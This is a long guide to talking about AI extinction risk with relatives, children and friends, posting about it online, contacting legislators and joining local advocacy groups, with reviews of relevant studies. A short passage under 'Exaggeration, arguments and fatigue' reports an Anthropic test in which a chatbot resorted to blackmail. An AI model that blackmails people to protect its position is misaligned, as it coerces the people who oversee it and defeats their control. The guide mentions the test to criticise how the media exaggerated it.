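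Those children were talking about their personal troubles, so the result is only weak evidence about adults discussing AI. But it would explain why the habit is hard to notice, since the friendship improves while the friends feel worse. It also fits Chan and colleagues' finding that people who discussed climate change more were later more anxious about it. Friends can easily fall into this kind of conversation about AI risk because there is alarming news most weeks and talking can't resolve any of it. If they have sent each other frightening headlines every night for a month and neither has learned anything or felt better, they could agree to stop.

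### Frightening someone who did not ask

At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, the audience's median estimate of AI risk rose in one evening from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Those people had chosen to hear about human extinction. A speaker needs a reason to frighten a cousin who came for dinner and didn't make that choice.

There are good reasons to tell a relative about AI risk, even if she might not cope well with it. Adults decide whether to have children, what to train for and how to vote, and they may want to know about a danger that bears on those choices. Keeping quiet to protect her is condescending. She has probably seen the news anyway, perhaps in its most lurid form, and a family member can tell her how much researchers disagree. If public pressure can reduce the risk, telling her also gives her a chance to take part.

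One reason for restraint is that a cousin who hears about AI risk bears the fear herself, starting that night, while any benefit from her concern is small, uncertain and shared with everyone on Earth. People also have a reasonable interest in not knowing some things. For example, most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder with no cure, choose not to take the genetic test that would tell them whether they will get it.

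That test is at least accurate, whereas Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) shows how widely estimates of AI risk vary. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given an estimate himself, says that anyone who does so "is really just making a wild guess". A speaker who frightens someone with the 99.99% figure alone is relying on one man's opinion.

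The comparison with Huntington's disease also has a weakness, because a patient's decision not to take a test mostly affects their own family, while AI policy depends on what many citizens know. That is a reason to inform the public, but it doesn't justify cornering a reluctant relative, whose knowledge will make almost no difference to policy. Adults are entitled to hear about AI risk or to decline the conversation.

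Since September 2026, naming the subject has usually been enough to let people decide whether to discuss it, because most people know roughly what it means. A speaker can ask, "Do you want to talk about the AI extinction stuff, or would you rather not?" It is better to let someone who is grieving, or who the speaker knows has severe anxiety, bring it up themselves.

### Talking with children

The case for bringing up AI risk is much weaker with young children. They can't vote, they have trouble judging how likely something is, and they can't easily leave a conversation with a parent. But older children may hear about it at school or on their phones, and a parent who refuses to discuss it leaves them to interpret it alone.

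The American Academy of Pediatrics suggests that parents talking with a child about disasters or frightening news ask what the child has already heard, give basic information, and leave out graphic details. This works for AI too, because a seven-year-old who asks whether robots will kill everyone may have just seen a film. A parent could answer, "Some people worry that computers could become dangerous, and lots of grown-ups are working on keeping them safe. What did you hear?" That is true, and it doesn't promise that nothing bad will happen. If the child is satisfied and wants to go and play, the conversation can end there.

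A psychologist writing in ParentMap, a parenting magazine, takes the warnings about AI seriously but tells parents to focus first on what their child is doing with chatbots in the bedroom. That seems right for most families, because parents can set rules for chatbot use right away and their child may need them.

Teenagers can discuss most of what adults can about AI risk, including the disagreement among researchers, but evidence from climate change suggests that many of them will take it hard. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Distress was greater among those who thought their government's response was inadequate. The survey can't show what parents should say, but a teenager who hears only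 that adults have failed to control AI would probably be more distressed than one who also hears what people are trying to do about it.

In *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, Karnal and Kreiter (2026) worry that darker conversation about AI distracts from what is starting to go right. It is fair to tell a teenager about new medicines as well as dangers, as long as the good news isn't a way to dodge their question.

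Parents also need someone other than their children to talk to about their own fear. A child who overhears a mother wondering whether she should have had children may conclude that she regrets having them. Nobody should ask a ten-year-old to convince the other parent that humanity may die out, even though Lawson's experiment found that children can change their parents' minds about climate change.

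### Setting limits

Asking permission at the start is easier if the listener also knows when the conversation will end. "Can I have ten minutes on this before the film?" is a smaller request than one for an open-ended talk, and either person can stop sooner. A couple who keep returning to the subject could set aside half an hour on Sundays and leave it alone the rest of the week. Therapists similarly teach chronic worriers to postpone their worries to a fixed time of day.

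When someone declines to talk about AI risk, the speaker should drop the subject. After "not tonight," the speaker can ask once more on a better day, but after "I don't want to hear about this," the speaker should wait until the other person brings it up, even if there is dramatic news in the meantime. Sending articles or raising the subject with a third person at the same table counts as another attempt. The speaker loses little by stopping, because someone who has refused twice is unlikely to agree the third time and may start avoiding the speaker.

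If a listener becomes frightened, the speaker should stop explaining. They can say how uncertain the estimates are and suggest one small thing the listener could do, such as writing to a representative, without pretending that it will fix the problem. The listener may also be relieved to hear that they are free to do nothing. It would be kind to message them the next day to ask how they are. Any reassurance has to be true. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. This may calm someone who fears a disaster this week, but AI improves so fast that the speaker should first check whether it is still true.

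Someone who relies on one skeptical partner for all their comfort puts a heavy load on that partner, and would do better to have a second person to talk to, perhaps in a local group. They can also limit their own strain by reading AI news once a day instead of every hour. Therapists quoted by Thriveworks suggest keeping a journal and challenging negative thoughts, though the latter needs some care with AI risk. A therapist can reasonably challenge the thought that everyone will certainly be dead in five years. But many AI researchers think there is some danger, and a worried person may stop trusting a therapist who treats that view as a symptom.

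A person whose worry disrupts daily life needs professional help, whether or not the danger is real. Warning signs include weeks of poor sleep, trouble working or looking after children, panic attacks, and being unable to stop checking the news. Doctors diagnose generalized anxiety disorder when excessive worry about many things lasts for at least six months and is hard to control, but people can see a doctor or therapist sooner. Anyone who talks about suicide needs help the same day. In the United States, they or a friend can call or text 988.

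## Sharing AI risk content on social media

Posting about AI risk takes less time than raising it with one relative, and more people may see it. An ordinary person's post rarely contains anything new about AI, but their friends learn from it that someone they know takes the subject seriously.

### How far posts travel

Most social media posts are not reshared. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) traced sharing on seven online services and sorted it into "cascades", each made up of one person who shared something independently and everyone who then shared it because of them, directly or through others. On every service, at least 73% of cascades consisted of the first person alone, and for news links on Twitter (now X), 95% did. People who started a cascade, or shared directly because of someone who did, accounted for between 94% and 99% of all sharing.

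*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) studied about a billion cascades on Twitter from 2011 and 2012. The average cascade, meaning an original post and the shares that followed from it, contained 1.3 posts. Every ten original posts therefore led to three more, or 0.23 new posts for each of the 13, far below the one-for-one rate that would keep a message spreading. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts. Popular cascades mostly grew large because a single account with a very large following shared the content, rather than through long chains of friends, though popular petitions spread more from person to person.

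Both studies counted shares, so a celebrity's post and a teacher's post each counted once. Views are probably more concentrated. The data also come from when Twitter mostly showed people posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Platforms now choose much more of what people see. At its 2025 US antitrust trial, Meta presented figures showing that users spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing posts from friends, down from 22% and 11% two years earlier. Links can reduce a post's reach further. In November 2024 Elon Musk, who owns X, advised users to describe an article in the main post and put the link in a reply. Platforms often change these rules, but someone with 200 online friends can't assume that all of them will see a post.

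### The Facebook voting experiment

One of the largest tests of whether friends influence each other online is about voting. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly divided adult US Facebook users into three groups on the day of the 2010 congressional elections:

- About 60 million people saw a banner encouraging them to vote. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had.
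- About 611,000 saw the same banner without the friends' pictures.
- About 613,000 saw no banner.

The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw the banner with friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no banner. The version without faces had no detectable effect.

Bond and colleagues also tested whether a banner shown to one person affected that person's friends. They classed the friends who interacted most on Facebook as close friends. The average user had about 10 close friends and 139 other friends. For each close friend who saw the banner with faces, a person's chance of voting rose by 0.224 percentage points. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting. The researchers estimated that the banner produced 340,000 extra votes, about 280,000 of them through close friends.

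The estimate for close friends is surprisingly large. The banner raised the chance of voting by only 0.39 points among the people who saw it. If its effect spread only through people it caused to vote, each extra vote would need a more than 50% chance of causing a given close friend to vote too. Friends may have influenced each other in other ways, such as by clicking the button or talking about the election, and Bond and colleagues suggest that face-to-face contact could explain part of the effect. The estimate is also not far outside the range that chance could produce, which runs from about −0.18 to 0.17. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), a conference abstract on a second trial in 2012, again reports that strong ties were important.

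Most people already approve of voting and know what to do on election day. A post about AI risk usually asks people to reconsider a belief or worry more, which is harder. If the result carries over at all, a post will matter mainly to the few people who would have listened to the sharer anyway.

### AI risk posts that reached millions

Jacob Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios. He was an insider, unlike almost everyone who shared his post, but that doesn't explain the size of his audience. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares him with two earlier insiders. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

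Lichtenberg attributes the size of Coxon's audience mostly to timing. Opposition to data centers had become a majority view in the spring, so the audience was already angry with the industry. Senior colleagues also publicly backed Coxon. Luck is another possible cause. When a few large accounts share a post early, it can look important, which leads others to share it. Lichtenberg points out that this can happen to true and false warnings alike, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was more credible than Sharma.

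Someone with 200 followers can't copy any of this, but they can post when a warning about AI is already in the news. Then they don't need to explain what AI risk is and can just say what they think of the warning.

### Videos and paid creators

AI safety groups have tried to reach large audiences with AI risk content. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make such content, and ControlAI has paid established YouTube creators. The careers organization 80,000 Hours started a YouTube channel called AI in Context. Its first long video dramatized AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress ends in disaster, and its second covered Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The table combines the Inquirer's figures with those 80,000 Hours published in December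 2025.

| Content | Views | Total cost | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, AI 2027 | 8.9 million | About $160,000 | 1.4 million hours watched, 197,000 new subscribers |
| 80,000 Hours, MechaHitler | 2.7 million | About $174,000 | 419,000 hours watched, 50,000 new subscribers |
| ControlAI, sponsored SciShow episode | 1.8 million | Not reported | Not reported |
| ControlAI, another paid collaboration | 1.6 million | Not reported | Not reported |
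| ControlAI, all videos on its own channel, 2025–26 | Just over 8,000 | Not reported | Not reported |

ControlAI reached about 200 times as many people through one paid video as through its whole channel, which suggests that an existing audience matters more than the message. The 80,000 Hours videos appeared on a new channel, but they had professional film-makers and the help of a newsletter sent to 500,000 people.

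Sharing links brought little of the traffic to the 80,000 Hours videos. Only 4% of the first video's traffic (about 356,000 views) and 1.1% of the second's came from outside YouTube, which includes links in group chats and on other social media. YouTube's recommendations and search probably supplied most of the rest. A strong public recommendation from Hank Green, one of the site's best-known science presenters, had no obvious effect on the second video's views.

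Much less is known about what the viewers did afterward. 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches or whether the videos change behavior. ControlAI (2026) reports that over 30,000 people used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers during a period when it published 14 videos with creators. It doesn't report how many of those people came from the videos.

One attempt to compare channels shows how uncertain such measurements are. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) multiplied minutes watched by scores for the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and their own agreement with that message, then divided by cost. One creator replied that they had understated his viewing time and overstated his costs, and that his short videos should score 389 instead of 18. Abramovitch defended the cost figure. *Rethinking the impact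 of AI safety videos* makes a more basic objection, that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the goal is for people to act.

There is some evidence that media coverage changes opinion in the short term. *AI X-risk in the News*, an older set of surveys, found that average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points after people read or watched a news item about extinction. But people in such surveys agree to pay attention, unlike those who scroll past a post. Concern also may not lead to action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized trial from March 2026, in which the research group Social Change Lab asked 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction was the least effective at making them willing to act. Since many people already believe in the danger without giving it priority, another million views may have less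 effect than one would expect.

### What posting does to the sharer

Posting can make people feel that they have done their part. In experiments published in 2014, Kirk Kristofferson and two colleagues found that people who made a small gesture of support for a cause in public were generally less willing to do something more substantial for it afterwards than people who made the gesture in private. The private gesture seems to have made people feel committed to the cause, while the public one partly satisfied their wish to look good. The effect weakened when people thought about how the cause fitted their own values, so it may be smaller for someone who is deeply worried about AI. Adrian Ward and colleagues later found that sharing an article made people feel more knowledgeable about its subject even when they hadn't read it. People can guard against both effects by reading an article before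 they share it and deciding in advance what they will do after posting.

### Exaggeration, arguments and fatigue

Creators have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, told an audience of creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and it then reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. He based the new word on a detail in Anthropic's paper, but someone who sees only the title can't tell that the events took place in a test. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, similarly objects that headlines and short videos widely repeated that a model chose blackmail 96% of the time without mentioning that the researchers had deliberately closed off its legitimate options. Anyone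 who shares such a title repeats the exaggeration to people who trust them.

People who share posts about AI may also pass on advertising without realizing it. Huxiu reports that the Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on advertisements in key US states, while Build American AI, which opposes stricter regulation, paid creators $5,000 for an optimistic post. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation from November 2026, found that campaigns had probably paid over 80 influencers on X to promote largely pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers", mostly without disclosing the payment. A paid video can still be accurate, but viewers have reason to be suspicious of strangers on both sides, which makes an unpaid comment from a friend more credible.

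A public post also invites public disagreement. Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen found in 2022 that people who are hostile in online political discussions tend to be hostile offline too, but that many more people see the hostility online. Someone who might concede a point one-on-one has a reputation to protect when 50 mutual friends are reading. If a friend objects in the comments, the sharer can thank them, correct any real mistake, and continue the conversation in private.

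Frequent posts wear people out. In 2020, Pew found that 55% of American adults who used social media felt worn out by the number of political posts they saw. That was an election year during a pandemic, but AI has been in the news almost as constantly since September 2026. A follower who mutes the sharer will miss any posts that might have interested them, and the sharer probably won't know they've been muted.

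### A post or five messages

No published trial appears to have compared a public post about AI risk with private messages. The table compares the two in an invented case where the sharer wants to start conversations, 200 acquaintances see the post, and five friends get the messages. All the percentages are guesses.

| | Public post | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| People who see it | 200 | 5 |
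| Share of them who read it properly | 10% | 80% |
| Share of readers who then discuss it with the sharer | 5% | 50% |
| Expected conversations | 1 | 2 |

In this example, the five messages start more conversations than the post, but not by much. The post would start more if over 1% of the people who saw it discussed it with the sharer, rather than the assumed 0.5%. The example also assumes that none of the 200 people are close friends of the sharer. In a typical mix from the Facebook experiment, about 13 would be close friends, and a post that all 13 read could easily start more conversations than five messages. However, the sharer can't make the platform show them the post, whereas a message almost certainly arrives.

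Private messages are a safer choice than a public post for someone who wants to talk with particular people. It's better to write each one separately, because friends who discover they received the same paragraph will feel like they're on a mailing list. A public post makes more sense when the sharer doesn't know who is interested or wants worried friends to see that they aren't alone.

In either case, the sharer's own words should come first. For example, a message could read, "Did you see the post by the guy who quit Anthropic? It's bothered me more than I expected. What did you make of it?" A bare link looks the same whoever posts it, and Bond and colleagues found no effect from a banner with information but no friends' faces. The sharer can add the link below or in a reply so that readers can check the source.

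A post about AI risk can also help the sharer decide whom to message. The people who like it might include someone the sharer wouldn't have thought to contact, such as a former colleague. A like may only mean that the person is fond of the sharer, so the first message should ask what they think about AI risk before suggesting that they do anything.

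## Turning conversation into political participation

A friend can come to share someone's worry about AI without doing anything a legislator would notice. Political participation means acts intended to influence government, such as voting, contacting a representative, attending a hearing or joining a campaign. People who talk about politics do more of these things, but that doesn't show that talking causes them to participate.

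### People who talk about politics are more active

McClurg (2003), in *Social Networks and Political Participation*, used a survey from South Bend, Indiana, during the 1984 presidential election. Respondents named up to three people they discussed politics with and reported how often they talked with each, in general and about politics. They also reported whether they had worked for a candidate, gone to a meeting or rally, displayed a sign or sticker, or donated money, and most had done none of these.

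How often people talked in general made no detectable difference, but how often they talked about politics did. McClurg estimated that someone with a high school diploma would do 0.16 of these activities on average if they never discussed politics with the other person, and 0.68 if they discussed it as often as the scale allowed.

People who are interested in politics both talk about it and take part in it. They also choose friends who share the interest, and volunteers meet talkative people on campaigns. Any of these would produce McClurg's result even if talking had no effect on participation. McClurg accepts that interest and talk probably increase each other.

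If the link is causal, conversations about AI policy should lead to some political activity, while general chat between the same friends should not. The effect would also be larger for college graduates. In McClurg's estimates, they did 0.10 more activities than people with only a high school diploma when neither group discussed politics, and 0.36 more when both groups discussed it often.

### The roommate studies

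One way around the problem is to study people who did not choose each other. Klofstad (2009), in *The Lasting Effect of Civic Talk on Civic Participation*, surveyed first-year students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which placed students in dormitories in an order set by lottery. In the 2003–04 school year, 1,044 students answered at least part of both the autumn and spring surveys, and 598 of them answered a third survey in 2007.

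Students rated how active they were in seven kinds of group, including charities, party organizations and student newspapers. At the end of the first year, those who discussed politics and current events with their roommate scored 2.9, compared with 2.1 for similar students who did not, which is the 38% increase Klofstad reports. Three years later the scores were 3.6 and 3.0, a 20% difference.

The percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. The maximum score is 21, the sum of seven ratings of 0 to 3, and 0.8 points is less than the step from "not at all active" to "not very active" in a single group. Being more active than average in high school made more difference than the conversations did.

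The lottery influenced who shared a room, but the students decided whether to discuss politics, and those who had been active in high school did so more. Klofstad tried to correct for this by comparing students who had been alike on 109 measures before they met, but the comparison can't remove differences that nobody measured.

Gomez and Pietryka (2025), in *Parents, Peers and Political Participation*, add that Klofstad relied on students' own reports and found no link between discussion and voting. They also object that many roommate pairs were not randomly assigned, although Klofstad says he left out students who chose their roommate.

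Gomez and Pietryka's study used public voting records for 225 pairs of randomly assigned roommates at Florida State University. In 2016, 63% of pairs either both voted or both didn't. When the students were randomly re-paired, the figure was 56%. Re-pairing them only within the same gender, residence hall and room type gave 60%, and a gap that small could be chance. Over three elections, though, real roommates matched more often than even this stricter comparison predicted. This is better evidence that people affect each other's participation, but Gomez and Pietryka did not measure what the roommates talked about. One may simply have gone along when the other went to vote.

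### Why talk might lead to action

Researchers have proposed three explanations for how conversation leads to political participation. The first is that people recruit each other. *Talk Leads to Recruitment* (Klofstad, 2007) supports this with evidence that students asked each other to join things during political discussions. The second is that people learn what is happening and how to take part. *Does Interpersonal Discussion Increase Political Knowledge?* pooled 134 studies and found a correlation of 0.15 between how often people discuss public affairs and how much they know. The third is that talking makes people more interested in politics.

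The explanations lead to different advice for conversations about AI. If conversation increases participation mainly through recruitment, talking without making a request will achieve little. If information matters most, the speaker should find out which committee has the bill. *The Electoral Relevance of Political Talk* (McClurg, 2006) supports the information explanation, because people whose companions knew more about politics participated more. If conversation works mainly by raising interest, it could help even without a request, though probably slowly.

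Klofstad thinks the effect lasts because participation is a habit. Once he accounted for how active students had been in their first year, the early conversations no longer predicted how active they were in their fourth year. So a small first act could matter more than its immediate result suggests. *Talking About Politics Boosts Civic Participation* reports that the difference was still there in 2012, but that only people already inclined to take part had become more active. The best person to ask about AI may therefore be someone who already coaches a team or goes to school board meetings.

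### Friends who disagree

Some conversations may make participation less likely. In *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation*, Mutz (2002) analyzed American surveys from 1992 and 1996. The more people's discussion partners disagreed with them, the less likely they were to vote and the later they made up their minds. Mutz suggested that hearing the other side left people ambivalent, and that taking a side risked upsetting someone they knew. Ambivalence explained only part of the pattern, and disagreement seemed to discourage conflict-averse people the most.

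Later evidence does not support a general effect of exposure to disagreement on political participation. *A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation* (Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) pooled 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants. The correlation between the two was 0.002, and the type of disagreement or participation made no difference.

Mutz has since revised her account. For *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025), she repeated her 1996 survey in 2020, this time counting allies and opponents separately instead of combining them in one measure. People with more like-minded discussion partners were more likely to vote and to take part in other ways. The number of opponents made no significant difference. This is again a correlation, and people who are already active may seek out allies.

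The 2002 account predicts that a worried person who argues about AI with a skeptical brother will become less likely to write to Congress. According to the 2025 account, the argument does little to discourage them, but a friend who shares their worry makes them more likely to write. The 2025 account fits the evidence better, so a speaker doesn't need to keep a listener away from skeptics and could offer to take action with the listener. But in both of Mutz's surveys, people with more like-minded company were less tolerant of political groups they disliked.

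### When talk is a hobby

The political scientist Eitan Hersh has a different objection, that people treat politics as entertainment. In *Politics is for Power, Not Consumption*, he uses the term "political hobbyism" for following the news obsessively, arguing about it and posting opinions. In his 2018 survey, a third of Americans said they spent at least two hours a day on politics. Four in five of those people, or about a quarter of the public, spent no time on real political work.

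Publishers Weekly's *Politics Is for Power*, a review of Hersh's book, gives the sample size as 1,000 people. Most said they had no time to volunteer, but more than half spent at least an hour a day reading about politics. That makes lack of time a poor excuse, but it doesn't prove that following politics as a hobby replaces volunteering, because people who gave it up might spend the time on other entertainment.

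According to Hidden Brain's *Passion Isn't Enough*, Hersh thinks people should use politics to gain power and persuade their neighbors, so he doesn't object to talking itself. If he is right, two friends who swap AI news every evening will be no more politically active after a year than when they began. They can check by asking whether either has done anything in the past month that someone in government could have noticed.

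### Asking for something specific

The best evidence that a friend's request leads to action comes from voting. In *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues studied Outvote, an app whose users chose contacts and texted them reminders to vote in the 2018 US midterm elections. When a user queued at least five people, the app skipped each with 5% probability, which created a control group without telling anyone. Because users often stopped before the end of their list or went back to skipped contacts, the researchers estimated the effect on people who received a text only because the app had not skipped them.

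For those people, a text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.3). Mass texts and emails usually raise it by less than one point. The interval is wide, and the figure may be too high for a typical acquaintance because the researchers analyzed only contacts who came early enough in a user's list and could be matched reliably to voting records.

A request can also influence people other than the one who receives it. Zucker (2021), in *Early voter vote tripling and follow-up variants in the 2020 Florida primary*, tested messages asking people who had already voted to remind three friends to vote. Turnout among the recipients' housemates from the same party rose by an average of 0.95 percentage points, including the housemates of recipients who ignored the message.

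Personal ties seem to help with harder requests too. Schwenzfeier and Settle found that campaigns recruit volunteers better through people they know than through impersonal contact, and that repeated campaign contact may even put volunteers off. Still, most adults know how to vote and approve of it. Few have written to a legislator about AI, so the request has to supply more:

- **A specific act.** "We should all do something" leaves the listener to work out what. "Would you email your representative and ask for a meeting?" can get a yes or a no.
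- **A date.** Before Pennsylvania's 2008 Democratic primary, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers had callers ask some voters when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. This raised turnout by 4.1 points among those reached, while an ordinary encouragement call had no detectable effect.
- **A named recipient.** Legislators pay most attention to people who can vote for them, so the speaker should look up who represents the listener, who may live in a different district.
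- **A follow-up.** The speaker can offer to call on the day. This also gives the listener a chance to say that they have changed their mind, which they should be free to do.

### How legislators respond

Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. That is a large effect, but the bill had no industry opponent comparable to AI companies, which can afford to lobby against rules they dislike.

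Legislators may respond partly because they don't know what voters think. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexicans about a spending proposal and sent half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their district wanted. Legislators may know even less about what voters think of AI. Few voters in The Argument's poll ranked it as a top issue, so many offices had probably received few letters about it before September.

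The form of contact also matters. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with congressional offices, has surveyed staff about what would influence a member who had not reached a firm decision. 94% said a constituent's visit would have at least some influence, and 92% said the same of an individually written email. These are the staff's own impressions, and they have some reason to say that constituent contact matters because handling it is part of their job.

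Written messages may also be losing value. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to 7,200 state legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators answered the AI-written ones only about two percentage points less often. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so a message drafted entirely by a chatbot gives the office little reason to think anyone cared enough to write it.

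People who visit a congressional office will probably meet staff. When Kalla and Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices, the member or chief of staff was available 2.4% of the time if the office thought the visitors were ordinary constituents, and 12.5% of the time if it knew they were donors. This difference is unfair, but junior staff can still report what a constituent asked for.

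### Decisions open in December 2026

The midterm elections are over and the next regular federal election is in November 2028, so for most Americans, contacting someone already in office is more useful for now. Any bill Congress has not passed expires when the current term ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors then have to reintroduce their bills, so early January is a good time to ask a representative to support one.

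| Place | What is coming | What a citizen can do |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | New term from January 3, 2027 | Ask a representative or senator to back a specific safety requirement, or to oppose overriding state AI laws |
| US states | Sessions open on December 7 in California, January 6 in New York and January 12 in Texas | Ask a state legislator to introduce or support a bill; testify at a committee hearing |
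| US federal agencies | Consultations open throughout the year | Search Regulations.gov for "artificial intelligence" and comment before the deadline |
| United Kingdom | Local elections in May 2027; general election due by August 2029 | Write to an MP or visit their local surgery; start or sign a parliamentary petition |

State legislatures deserve more attention than they usually get. In 2025, California and New York enacted laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and politicians in Washington have since argued over whether to override such laws. State legislators also represent fewer people than most members of Congress and have fewer staff, so a constituent can often reach them directly. People can approach legislators of either party, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found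 that people in both parties think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

In July 2024, the British government announced that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced such a bill. Constituents can ask their MP what happened to that plan. By convention, MPs deal only with their own constituents, so the message should include the sender's home address. The government responds to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers those that reach 100,000 for debate.

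### Whether constituents have changed AI policy

No published study appears to have tested whether constituents' messages changed a legislator's vote on AI. The most promising case is from July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision meant to block state regulation of AI for ten years. Campaign groups had urged people to call their senators. But governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had also objected, and such a lopsided vote doesn't show whose objections influenced senators.

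ControlAI's campaign in Britain is similarly hard to interpret. By December 2025, over 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Supporters had used its tools to write to them, but ControlAI's staff had also briefed many of them in person. A signature on a statement is also much easier to get than a law. Pressure sometimes fails. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on safety testing that supporters had campaigned hard for.

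The case for contacting legislators about AI therefore rests mainly on experiments about other subjects. Those experiments are strong enough evidence to justify sending an email and spending an hour in a meeting, but not to promise the listener that either will work.

### From the kitchen table to a district office

In this invented example, Nina has coffee with her cousin Rosa, a school nurse, on Sunday, December 6. Nina is the one who talked with her brother Paul over the washing-up. Rosa already thinks advanced AI could end in disaster, but she has never contacted a politician and assumes nobody would read what she wrote.

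Nina has looked up Rosa's representative, whom we'll call Ellen Marsh. "Would you ask her office for a meeting in January?" she says. "I'll come with you. If you'd rather not, that's fine." Rosa says she wouldn't know what to say. They write down one question: will Marsh support a bill requiring independent safety tests before companies release their most advanced AI? Rosa agrees to send the email by Wednesday, and Nina says she'll call Rosa that evening.

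On Wednesday, Rosa has forgotten to send the email, so she sends it while Nina is on the phone. In it, she gives her address and asks for a 20-minute meeting at the local office. A week later she has had no answer, so she calls. The scheduler offers her January 14 with a staff member named Tom.

Tom is 25 and covers AI along with transport, veterans and farming. Rosa tells him she lives in the district and is afraid people could lose control of advanced AI, which could kill a great many people or everyone. She adds that researchers disagree about how likely this is. When she asks her question, Tom says the congresswoman takes the issue very seriously. "Is that a yes, a no, or hasn't she decided?" Rosa asks. He says he thinks she hasn't decided.

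Rosa emails Tom the same evening to thank him, repeats the question in one sentence, and asks for an answer by January 29. The reply comes in February and has two polite paragraphs that don't answer the question. But Rosa now has Tom's name and email address, and when a senator introduces a testing bill in March, she writes to him again without Nina having to ask.

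## Joining or starting a local group

A local group gives people who worry about AI risk company and regular tasks, so their involvement no longer depends on one friend staying in touch. Some groups campaign for policy, some teach skills, and others meet only to talk.

### Groups that campaign

PauseAI has groups in more than 15 countries, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026). PauseAI Global (2026) distinguishes informal local groups from chapters, which have a core team and have shown they can run sustained campaigns. In the United States, newcomers will more often find PauseAI US, a separate organization with its own leaders. According to *Local Group Leader*, a volunteer listing from early 2026, it is in 20 cities.

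People confuse PauseAI with PauseAI US. *Best way to start a local group* describes a volunteer who applied to start a chapter of PauseAI US, thinking it was PauseAI. More than a month later, the volunteer still had no reply and had set up a coffee meetup instead.

PauseAI recommends meetings of about an hour, anywhere from weekly to monthly. In its sample agenda, volunteers report what they have done, discuss priorities and coming events, and each name something they will do before the next meeting. A first-time visitor can reasonably say they only came to listen. The tasks include handing out flyers, writing to newspapers, showing documentaries, protesting and meeting congressional staff, and none requires a technical background. PauseAI US planned four days of lobbying training and congressional meetings in Washington in April 2026 (*PauseCon US*).

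Leading a group takes much more than joining one. The listing calls for strong organizing experience and 5 to 15 hours a week, while *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* calls for 5 to 10 hours a week and knowledge of AI governance.

ControlAI invites supporters in the United States to join "Citizens Chapters", which it describes as social, welcoming places to meet people nearby. It offers the same in Britain. It doesn't say how many American chapters there are or where they are, so people have to sign up to find one. ControlAI wants a global ban on superintelligence and doesn't support measures that don't address the extinction risk, such as data center moratoriums, so its chapters wouldn't suit someone whose main complaint is a nearby data center.

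Humans in Control, founded in January 2026, wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. According to *Announcing Humans in Control* (2026), it concentrates on states that vote early in the primaries and particularly wants students, parents, and people in small cities or rural areas. Its volunteers give presentations, recruit others, and lead teams, and they can do much of the work from home. Encode's *Our Chapters* describes a network of 1,300 high school and college students in over 40 states and 30 countries. In Britain, Pull The Plug's *About Us* calls for citizens' assemblies with binding powers over AI, which people can support without believing in AI risk.

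Several of these groups are short of money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that donors have badly underfunded them, though Gates has a stake in the question as the founder of Humans in Control. In 2026, PauseAI's international organization had enough money to last until October, and a later donation was expected to add two months. Its Australian volunteers planned to continue whatever happened. A newcomer may want to check that a group has met recently before traveling to a meeting.

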